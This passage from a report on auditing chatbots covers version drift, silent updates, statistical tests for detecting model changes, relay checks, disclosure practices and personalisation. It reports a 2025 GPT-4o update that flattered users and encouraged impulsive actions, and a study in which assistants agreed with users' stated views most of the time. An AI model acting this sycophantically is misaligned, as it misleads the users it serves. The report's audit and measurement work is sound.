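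An audit that spreads its queries evenly from day 6 to day 15 will measure a refusal rate of 40 per cent. This figure averages two versions of the chatbot, neither of which refused at that rate. It also understates the monthly rate, because half the audit's queries went to the old version, which handled only a third of the month's questions. If the auditor knows the date of the update, weighting the old version's rate by one-third and the new version's by two-thirds gives the correct monthly rate of 46.7 per cent.

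Suppose the same ten-day audit compares English with Spanish, and the script sends all the English questions before the Spanish ones. The measured refusal rates will be 20 per cent in English and 60 per cent in Spanish, even though the chatbot treated both languages identically on every day of the month. This mistake is easy to make, because a script that works through a spreadsheet sorted by language will send the questions in that order.

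Jumps of this size may well occur in practice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, while GPT-5's did not rise. But each topic had about ten pages and the system sent each page once per round, so the rise amounts to only roughly four more refusals. With 421 topics, one or two could conceivably jump that far by chance.

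### Grok in November 2025

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, measured a much clearer change on a chatbot's website. They asked chatbots to rate how well science supports a statement from 0 to 100, replying with only a number. The target statement moves from accepted ideas about kin selection to the claim that migration erodes a population's genetic continuity. They modelled it on the work of Frank Salter, an ethnonationalist writer whose theory mainstream evolutionary biologists reject. Two control prompts used a textbook account of natural selection, which should score about 100, and the claim that children inherit the muscles their parents built through exercise, which should score about 0.

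The researchers collected answers in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026. The first two rounds covered one model each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok. The third round covered 20 model versions through APIs and eight through websites, and the fourth covered 24 through APIs and nine through websites. Scripts sent prompts to the APIs 20 to 30 times per condition, in random order and at temperature zero. The researchers tested the websites by hand, using two accounts per model and a new chat for every run.

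Grok's average scores for the target statement were as follows:

| Round | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 (Grok 4) | 33.2 (range 10–92) | 24.8 |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 (Grok 4) | 71.0 (range 70–75) | 24.8 |
| 23 to 24 November 2025 (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14 to 15 February 2026 (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 5.5 (range 0–42) | 75.0 |

Within two weeks, the scores from Grok 4's website went from erratic to consistently high, while its API average did not change. All the chatbots scored the uncontroversial biology controls correctly in every round, between 95 and 100 for natural selection and between 0 and 5 for inherited muscles. An auditor who had checked only the API, or only the controls, would have missed the change. But the API is not always steadier. Kaplan cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues in which GPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed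 under the same API name.

Scarso and colleagues attribute the change to a silent update. On 7 November, Elon Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about new system prompts for Grok, but xAI published no documentation. The website may instead have started sending questions to a Fast model, which would fit the study's figures at least as well. In the third round, Grok 4 still scored about 24 through the API, but Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 in all 20 runs and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between 70 and 75. Scarso and colleagues also describe the change as happening overnight, but their first two rounds were five days apart, so it could have been more gradual.

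The samples are small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise. If the first round had 15 website runs, as some later tests did, the standard error of its average would be about 8 points, and the average rose by 38. A bigger concern is that the study used only two accounts. Companies sometimes try an update on some users first, and two accounts cannot show how many people received this one. The study also tested only one target statement. The repeated runs give a precise measure of how Grok rated that statement, but they don't show how it handled pseudo-science in general, and people rarely ask a chatbot for just a number. The study is therefore good evidence that a large, undocumented change took place, but weak evidence about how it affected ordinary conversations.

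The November scores were high, but in February 13 of 15 website runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction rather than a considered judgement, partly because one run answered 40 and then gave 0 as well. Whatever the cause, the November average would have been too high by 66 points in February.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

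Version drift first attracted wide attention in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On a task that required deciding whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to four, because the June version did not follow the instruction to work step by step and gave only its final answer. Many users took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become worse, but Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say so in general.

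Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in an expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat, and later fine-tuning can bring those abilities out or suppress them. They also found that every number in the first version of the study's test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only their usual guess had changed.

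The 84.0 and 51.1 per cent figures come from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers are composite. The fall is still large, probably because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March version could identify even numbers as composite but usually misclassified composites with large factors. A biased choice of prompts can therefore bias the estimate of how much a system has changed, as well as the estimate of its accuracy at any one time.

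Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the study doesn't show a loss of ability. For most audits this makes little difference, because an ability that the model no longer displays is of little use to users. The distinction between ability and behaviour matters more when an auditor explains a result. In the study's programming task, for example, the June version of GPT-4 often added text around its code, so the answer failed a test of whether it would run unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the study did not check whether the code was correct. The revised version also tested what the code did.

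Chen and colleagues could query the old model after the new one had come out because both versions were still available as snapshots, an advantage most later auditors did not have. They also repeated questions to the same version to see how often its answers changed, and Kaplan reports rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. In a second arithmetic task, 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June, far more than repetition alone would probably produce.

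### Updates the companies confirmed

Auditors rarely have a company's own timetable of version drift, but OpenAI published one for its GPT-4o update of April 2025. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An audit of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from 21 to 30 April would have collected answers from the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again. Comparing an audit from 22 April with one from 30 April would have shown no change, because both would have tested the old model.

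OpenAI traces the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had not tested specifically for sycophancy before launch, and its general evaluations looked good. It admits it did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. A release note appeared on 25 April, but according to OpenAI it described improvements to memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics. An auditor who read it would have known GPT-4o had changed but had no reason to test for flattery.

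Anthropic confirmed a more complicated case in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to three separate changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, a change it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, and it fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew on 20 April after one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. The API was unaffected.

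Because these changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The idle-session bug would have been especially hard for an outside auditor to catch. Scripts usually send one query after another and open a new conversation for each, so they never leave a session idle for an hour. In the bias formula, w was zero for every situation where the bug occurred. Daily testing would not have helped unless the test included a pause of that length.

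Developers also now routinely update models without changing their names. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, on 5 May 2026 and updated it on 28 May. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* describes a later revision. A month-long audit can easily span one of these updates even if nothing goes wrong.

### Designing an audit around drift

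Auditors usually prevent a chatbot update from creating false differences between groups by interleaving the conditions. The script mixes English and Spanish questions in random order instead of finishing one language first. In the invented month, both languages would then show about 40 per cent from day 6 to day 15, and the false gap of 40 points would almost vanish. A small gap could remain because a shuffled list may by chance put slightly more of one language before the update. With 1,000 questions in each language, this imbalance would typically shift the comparison by about 0.9 points.

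Sending both versions of each question at the same moment and averaging the differences within pairs removes even that. If a comparison has several arms, such as five languages, the script should send all five together. This works only if the accounts receive updates together. They may not during a gradual rollout, so the auditor should rotate the accounts among the languages or give each language several accounts.

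Interleaving protects comparisons but does not correct the overall refusal rate, which remains 40 per cent instead of 46.7. It can also hide a change in the gap being measured. If the update had raised refusals only in Spanish, the pooled result would show a gap of 20 points, although the gap was zero before the update and 40 points after it. To separate the two periods, the auditor needs the date and time of every answer. A date for each batch may be too coarse. AI Watchman, for example, takes about ten days to complete a round and labels all the answers with the date the batch finished.

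To detect changes in the system, the auditor can also repeat a fixed set of prompts throughout the audit and formally test whether any shift exceeds chance. The set should include prompts on the subject of the audit, because control prompts alone can miss a change. Grok's control scores stayed the same while its rating of the target statement more than doubled. The auditor should also send each prompt several times from the beginning. When refusals about abortion rose in September 2025, Dai and colleagues sent four of their pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and an unrelated page never. It had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds, but without 100 earlier answers to compare, Dai and colleagues could conclude only that refusals had probably increased.

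The audit procedure has to stay fixed too. From 15 August 2025, AI Watchman shortened long pages and tried again whenever a GPT model refused because of length, which was the reason for most of GPT-4.1's refusals. A comparison of July with September therefore mixes a change in the model with a change in the audit. Using a second language model to grade the answers can cause the same problem, because that model may drift as well. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same both times. The simplest way to ensure this is to save all the answers and grade them together at the end, in random order and with one snapshot of the grader.

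Kaplan also recommends a null test, which works like a twin control for whole samples. The auditor measures how much two samples from the same unchanged model typically differ, to judge how large a shift between two dates must be to suggest a real change. The auditor has to collect both samples close together, before the company can change the system.

An audit report should state the dates of its queries next to the result. The name "ChatGPT" may cover several systems, so the claim "ChatGPT refuses 20 per cent of these questions" may stop being true after an update. Writing "ChatGPT refused 20 per cent of these questions on 5 November" avoids this problem. An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about the whole month has to either spread the queries across it in proportion to use or assume that the chatbot behaved the same way on days without queries.

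## Detecting a change of version from outside

An auditor who knows the date of an update can analyse the answers from before and after it separately. If the company doesn't announce the update, the auditor has to infer it from the answers, which vary from day to day even without one.

Statisticians treat detecting a change of version as a two-sample problem. Let P be the distribution of answers to a set of prompts in one period and Q the distribution in a later one. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same. A test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, which grows as the samples become less alike. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if nothing has changed. The auditor reports a change when the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change.

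### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built such a test for whole answers in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts in both periods and scores the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same period match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different periods match at 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. Without a change, it should be close to zero.

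To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test, which pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets by chance alone. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a statistic of at least 6. The test requires no theory about how a language model's answers vary.

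Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They altered some copies by storing the weights with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run, and others by adding a hidden statistical watermark to their output. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent.

They then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) in the summer of 2024, from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. The gap for Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as large as the gap between that model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

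Outside auditors cannot run the weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, so they have to compare new answers with earlier ones from the same service.

### Log-probability tracking

Comparing whole answers is an inefficient way to detect a small change, because most of the variation in them comes from random token sampling. Chauvin and colleagues avoid that variation by looking at the probabilities from which the software draws each token. Some APIs return the natural logarithms of these probabilities on request, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A token with a probability of 61 per cent has a log-probability of about −0.5.

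The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the candidate tokens. Rounding noise makes these values fluctuate slightly, so the auditor repeats the request and averages each candidate's values within each of the two periods being compared. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, the auditor uses the lowest value on that list, since the missing value cannot be higher. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a candidate's two averages, averaged over all the candidates.

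In this invented example, the auditor sends three requests on each of two days, and the API returns two candidate tokens:

| | "Hello" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's requests | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −1.15, −1.20, −1.25 |
| Monday's average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Tuesday's requests | −0.58, −0.60, −0.62 | −0.95, −1.00, −1.05 |
| Tuesday's average | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so the statistic is 0.15. There are 20 ways to divide six requests into two groups of three. Only the actual division and the same division with Monday and Tuesday swapped give a statistic of at least 0.15. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10 per cent, the lowest possible with three requests a day. With ten requests in each period there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

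A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and most other modifications alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its response to nearly any prompt. In the experiments, a 33-token prompt performed only about 1 per cent better than "x".

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models. They fine-tuned some copies on as little as one example, and altered others by removing a fraction of the weights or adding random noise to the weights. They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The knowledge test in the comparison had 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra.

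| Method | AUC | Cost of a year's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour at the prices the study used for GPT-4.1, so 14 cents buys 8,760 requests. The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap substantially (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the difference in cost is much better established than the difference in accuracy. Log-probability tracking had a clear advantage on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 and model equality testing needed half. The low AUC of model equality testing is compatible with its 77.4 per cent power in the earlier experiments, because many of the changes in this study were far smaller.

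### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes were on open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, but this explains only part of the difference. The seven providers that host such models account for 31.5 of the study's 42.8 endpoint-years, and their endpoints changed about 1.1 times per year each. The rate for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together was about 0.3. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but a customer who pays a host to run them still depends on the host not to change them.

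OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes over 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average endpoint's rate, they would have changed about six times, so OpenAI's API was probably steadier than most. Its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

The field study also used a stricter alarm than the permutation test. Each hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A statistic of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the 0.15 in the example would not have counted. The strict rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it also means OpenAI's record rules out only large, sudden shifts. A gradual rollout could go undetected because each day would differ little from the one before.

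Nobody confirmed any of the 37 detected changes. The researchers asked four providers about some of them. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case, at the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was probably a superficial change in the tokeniser, the program that converts between tokens and text.

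The method works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. Of the 710 working endpoints the researchers tried on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 23 per cent did. Chat apps do not display them. Grok's website changed in November 2025 while its API average stayed the same, and sending "x" to the API every hour would presumably have missed that change too. Sending "x" also cannot reveal a change that depends on what the user writes, such as OpenAI's decision to send messages showing acute distress to a different model.

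### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by part of the same team, describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. With a border input, rounding noise determines which of the tied tokens is chosen, so repeated requests give different tokens. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

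The softmax formula shows why a low temperature makes an update easier to detect. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which would take a very large number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 per cent.

More generally, if a small update changes the gap between two tokens' scores by δ, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one answer is

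p(1 − p)δ²/T²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens and T the temperature. For tied tokens, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. For tokens that aren't tied, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T² does, and the ratio falls to zero. The same low temperature that makes a border input extremely sensitive makes an ordinary prompt useless.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The auditor then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and later checks them with three requests each. If two tokens are exactly tied, a prompt's three later answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence. Agreement on all five will happen by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

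On a larger set of altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, even at temperature zero, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. This is about three times the share of endpoints that returned log-probabilities, although the samples differed and the one used for border inputs excluded expensive models.

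Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. A public record confirmed one of them. The provider Together AI had announced that from 29 January it would redirect requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters.

Border inputs don't solve the problem for chat apps, where users normally cannot set the temperature. At ordinary temperatures a tie gives little advantage, so the auditor must again compare many answers. Reasoning models can also cause problems on APIs. On two Amazon endpoints, the researchers could not see the first token because the provider hid the model's reasoning.

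### Monitoring without accumulating false alarms

A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is reasonable for one comparison, but an auditor who runs it daily on fresh samples has a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports a similar problem in checks on language models that grade other models' answers. A standard test on a moving window raised false alarms in 75 per cent of the data streams without drift on one dataset and 67 per cent on another.

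Statisticians have developed e-values for this situation. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains the idea as a bet. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets, at fair odds, that the system has changed. If it hasn't, no strategy can be expected to make money, and by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the results after every answer and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

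Suppose a chatbot refuses 20 per cent of a certain kind of question, and the auditor wants to know if the rate rises. One possible bet doubles the stake after each refusal and multiplies it by 0.75 after each other answer. This bet is fair because, at the old rate, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. If the rate rises to 60 per cent, ten answers might contain six refusals, which would bring the stake to 2⁶ × 0.75⁴ = 20.3 and set off the alarm.

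This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the old rate exactly. If the old rate was actually 25 per cent, the bet would make money on average without any change in the system. The bet also loses money steadily while the system stays the same. After 100 answers at the old rate, the stake would typically be about 0.0001, and a rise to 60 per cent would then take about 40 answers to detect instead of ten. *E-detectors* (2022) remedies this by repeatedly opening new bets with small stakes. The limit on false alarms still holds as long as the starting stakes add up to no more than 1.

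*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests and converts the answers into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content. It compares these with a baseline set using a permutation test, and combines the results over time using e-values. Because the baseline stays fixed until an alarm, the system can detect a gradual change that a comparison of neighbouring days would miss.

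In controlled trials, the detection method caught a new model, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no alarm before any of these changes, but the trials were too few and too short to measure its false-alarm rate. Every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would distort all of them in the same direction. The method of combining them has to allow for that.

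The system also monitored several providers of the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while no check of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, did. A provider that sends requests to a changing mix of machines may be permanently unstable, in which case it makes little sense to look for a single date of change. In December, the provider Parasail confirmed that one alarm was caused by its move to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

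### Relay services

Relays resell access to many companies' models through one API, often at a discount. An auditor who uses one needs to know whether it passes requests on to the named model unchanged. The auditor can check this with the same two-sample tests, comparing outputs from the relay and the official API instead of outputs from two dates.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the frequencies of their choices identify them fairly well. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, separated all 16 models in the study from one another on average. For the four models whose audit costs were calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and more than 99.5 per cent of the decisions were correct.

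The test can also fail a relay that serves the right model with different settings. When the researchers added a persona or made other large changes to the configuration, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, caused frequent failures for some models. A failed test therefore shows that the relay's answers are a poor substitute for those of the official API, but it doesn't prove fraud.

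Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Answers to factual questions differed from the official API's at seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others. With so few relays, chance could explain the difference between the price groups (p = 0.07). Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. They may have added hidden text to the prompts or counted tokens differently.

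When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. They collected new official answers in each round, so a change in the official model could not be mistaken for a change in the relay. One successful check at the start of an audit is therefore not enough to show that a relay is reliable throughout it.

### What companies disclose

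A company can date an update exactly and explain it, which no statistical test can do. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how often companies do so. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about the public documents and APIs of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but these mostly record new models and prices. Only four document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, according to the text, although the score printed beside that figure is three. None of the seven developers with a chat app names the snapshot it runs on. The scoring is strict on this point and gives OpenAI no credit for its alias for the model currently used in ChatGPT.

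None of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model being served is the one in the company's published safety evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't explain how these names correspond to gpt-5-2025-08-07, which the API offered. A technical solution seems feasible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the code identifies.

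One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. This matters little for a question such as whether a changelog exists, but more for the finding that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five prohibit using their services to develop competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall count because a company could apply such a clause to benchmarking. They point out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university research group.

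Some APIs also return technical information with each answer. OpenAI's included a code called system_fingerprint, which was supposed to identify the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected it 69,600 times between March and May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt to six model names. Each name, even those of dated snapshots, returned between 37 and 223 different codes, so an auditor who treated every new code as a new version would have seen changes constantly.

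The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the two other GPT-4o snapshots, which strongly suggests that it pointed to the August snapshot. OpenAI has since marked the field containing these codes as deprecated, and its newer API doesn't return it.

### After an alarm

Detecting a change does not show whether the behaviour under audit has changed. Parasail's new hardware altered the distribution of answers, but that is no reason to think the model began to refuse more questions. When Gao and colleagues tested their measure of distance on programming problems, it explained about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences between models (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models worded their answers very differently but were almost equal in accuracy, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways.

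A system's answers can also change when the model does not. For example, a company may add a filter that blocks answers about one election. The response to "x" would then stay the same, and an auditor who relied on log-probabilities would conclude that nothing had changed.

After an alarm, the auditor has to send the audit's own prompts again and compare the rates before and after. This takes far more queries than the monitor used to raise the alarm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20 to 30 per cent, the auditor needs about 290 independent answers from each period. The monitor can show when those extra queries are worthwhile, but the audit still needs a fixed set of prompts that runs throughout, because the behaviour can change without setting off the monitor.

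## Personalised answers and the choice of a test user

Two people who ask the same version of a chatbot the same question at the same moment may get different answers, partly by chance and partly because the system has different information about them. An auditor always sends queries as some kind of user, and that choice affects the results even if the auditor opens a new account and keeps the default settings.

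### What a chatbot can use

Websites personalise their pages using the visitor's browser, language, location and cookies. A chat app can use these too, but it also has text that users have written about themselves. In its autumn 2026 version, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources used for personalisation as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, though these vary by plan and region. Saved memories are details that a user asks ChatGPT to remember or that it stores unprompted. Custom instructions are the user's standing directions about what ChatGPT should consider and how it should respond. ChatGPT may also use personal details in its web searches, so when a vegetarian asks about restaurants, it can find different web pages as well as give a different answer.

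Google's Gemini has a similar optional feature called Personal Intelligence, which uses past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps. According to Google, it is on by default in every new chat, so a script has to switch it off each time. Switching it off doesn't stop Gemini from saving the chat and using it to personalise later ones. If an auditor asks 200 questions about elections with the feature off and then turns it back on, Gemini may personalise its answers for someone with a strong interest in elections.

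ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but they can read existing ones. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes two options, Personalized and Unpersonalized, and the user cannot switch between them once the conversation has started. Notebookcheck found both on a free account in Germany on 29 August 2026. An auditor who opens a temporary chat without checking the option may therefore be testing a personalised system. Even an unpersonalised chat may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, so an audit of how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis can exclude that context only by using an account with no history.

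Other cues are in the question itself, so a new account doesn't remove them. For example, an auditor who writes "as a conservative, I think…" has described a user to the assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a baseline assistant with no special persona agreed with users' stated views between 71.7 and 79.9 per cent of the time. These figures don't measure how much the cue mattered, because the assistant would have given some of those answers anyway.

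### Different items or different text

On a website, personalisation mostly changes which existing items a visitor sees. The videos that Foerderer's Safari scraper missed were still on the site, and a scraper with another profile could find them. A researcher can get closer to the full catalogue by pooling results from enough profiles, though this is already hard in practice. *Challenges in archiving the personalized web*, by Le Merrer, Penzo and colleagues, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of versions of the web that makes it difficult to decide which ones an archive should keep.

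In a chatbot, personalisation changes the content itself, so there is no fixed catalogue that an auditor could complete by pooling answers from many profiles. Pooling a thousand profiles gives a thousand texts, and the next user may get another. The auditor also cannot count the items two users have in common, as Foerderer did, because two answers rarely have the same wording. The auditor first has to reduce each answer to something comparable, such as a list of five films or whether the chatbot refused. The audit can then miss some personalisation, because two users may receive the same five films with quite different explanations, and comparing the lists would show no difference.

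### A user with no history

If every query comes from a fresh account with memory switched off, differences between answers come mainly from the prompts, the version or chance. But such users are probably rare, because people are unlikely to have switched off a feature they don't know about. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked ChatGPT users in April and May 2025 whether they knew about its memory feature. Sixty-eight per cent did not, and neither did 55 per cent of those whose memory already contained entries.

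They may do so once they learn about it. When the participants first saw their memories, 91 per cent said they would use the feature. After they had asked their personalised chatbots a series of questions, only 26 per cent still said so. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, but the share of users with memory off could change substantially.

An audit that uses only blank accounts gives no direct information about other users. Suppose blank accounts make up 5 per cent of use, and the auditor finds a certain fault in 10 per cent of their answers. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × r, where r is the unknown rate for everyone else. If r could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 95.5 per cent. If other evidence shows that r is within five percentage points of the blank accounts' rate, the overall rate is between 5.25 and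 14.75 per cent. How well the audit describes ordinary use therefore depends almost entirely on that other evidence.

For many audits this doesn't matter, because personalisation is only a nuisance. An auditor who wants to know whether an update increased refusals, or whether a chatbot answers differently in Spanish, should keep the user constant, which is easiest with a blank account. The result strictly applies only to blank accounts, but a large change in the model would probably affect other users too.

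An auditor who tests whether women and men get different financial advice is studying personalisation itself, and so needs test users who differ in gender. To estimate how often people receive false statements, an auditor has to include personalised answers in proportion to their share of use.

### Eight hundred real accounts

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared the answers that real users get with those from an API. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up a quarter of the sample. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey.

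Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. The participants used GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers sent the same prompts to both models through the API at a temperature of 1.

They also created three kinds of sock puppet by placing extra text before the question in the API request. For the history puppets, this text was a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For the retrieval puppets, they searched 478,000 WildChat conversations for the 100 closest in meaning to each question. For the profile puppets, the text was a short description of an invented person.

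To measure how much the recommendations varied, the researchers took 100 answers from each group and counted the different items, calculated how often the five most popular items appeared, and computed the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

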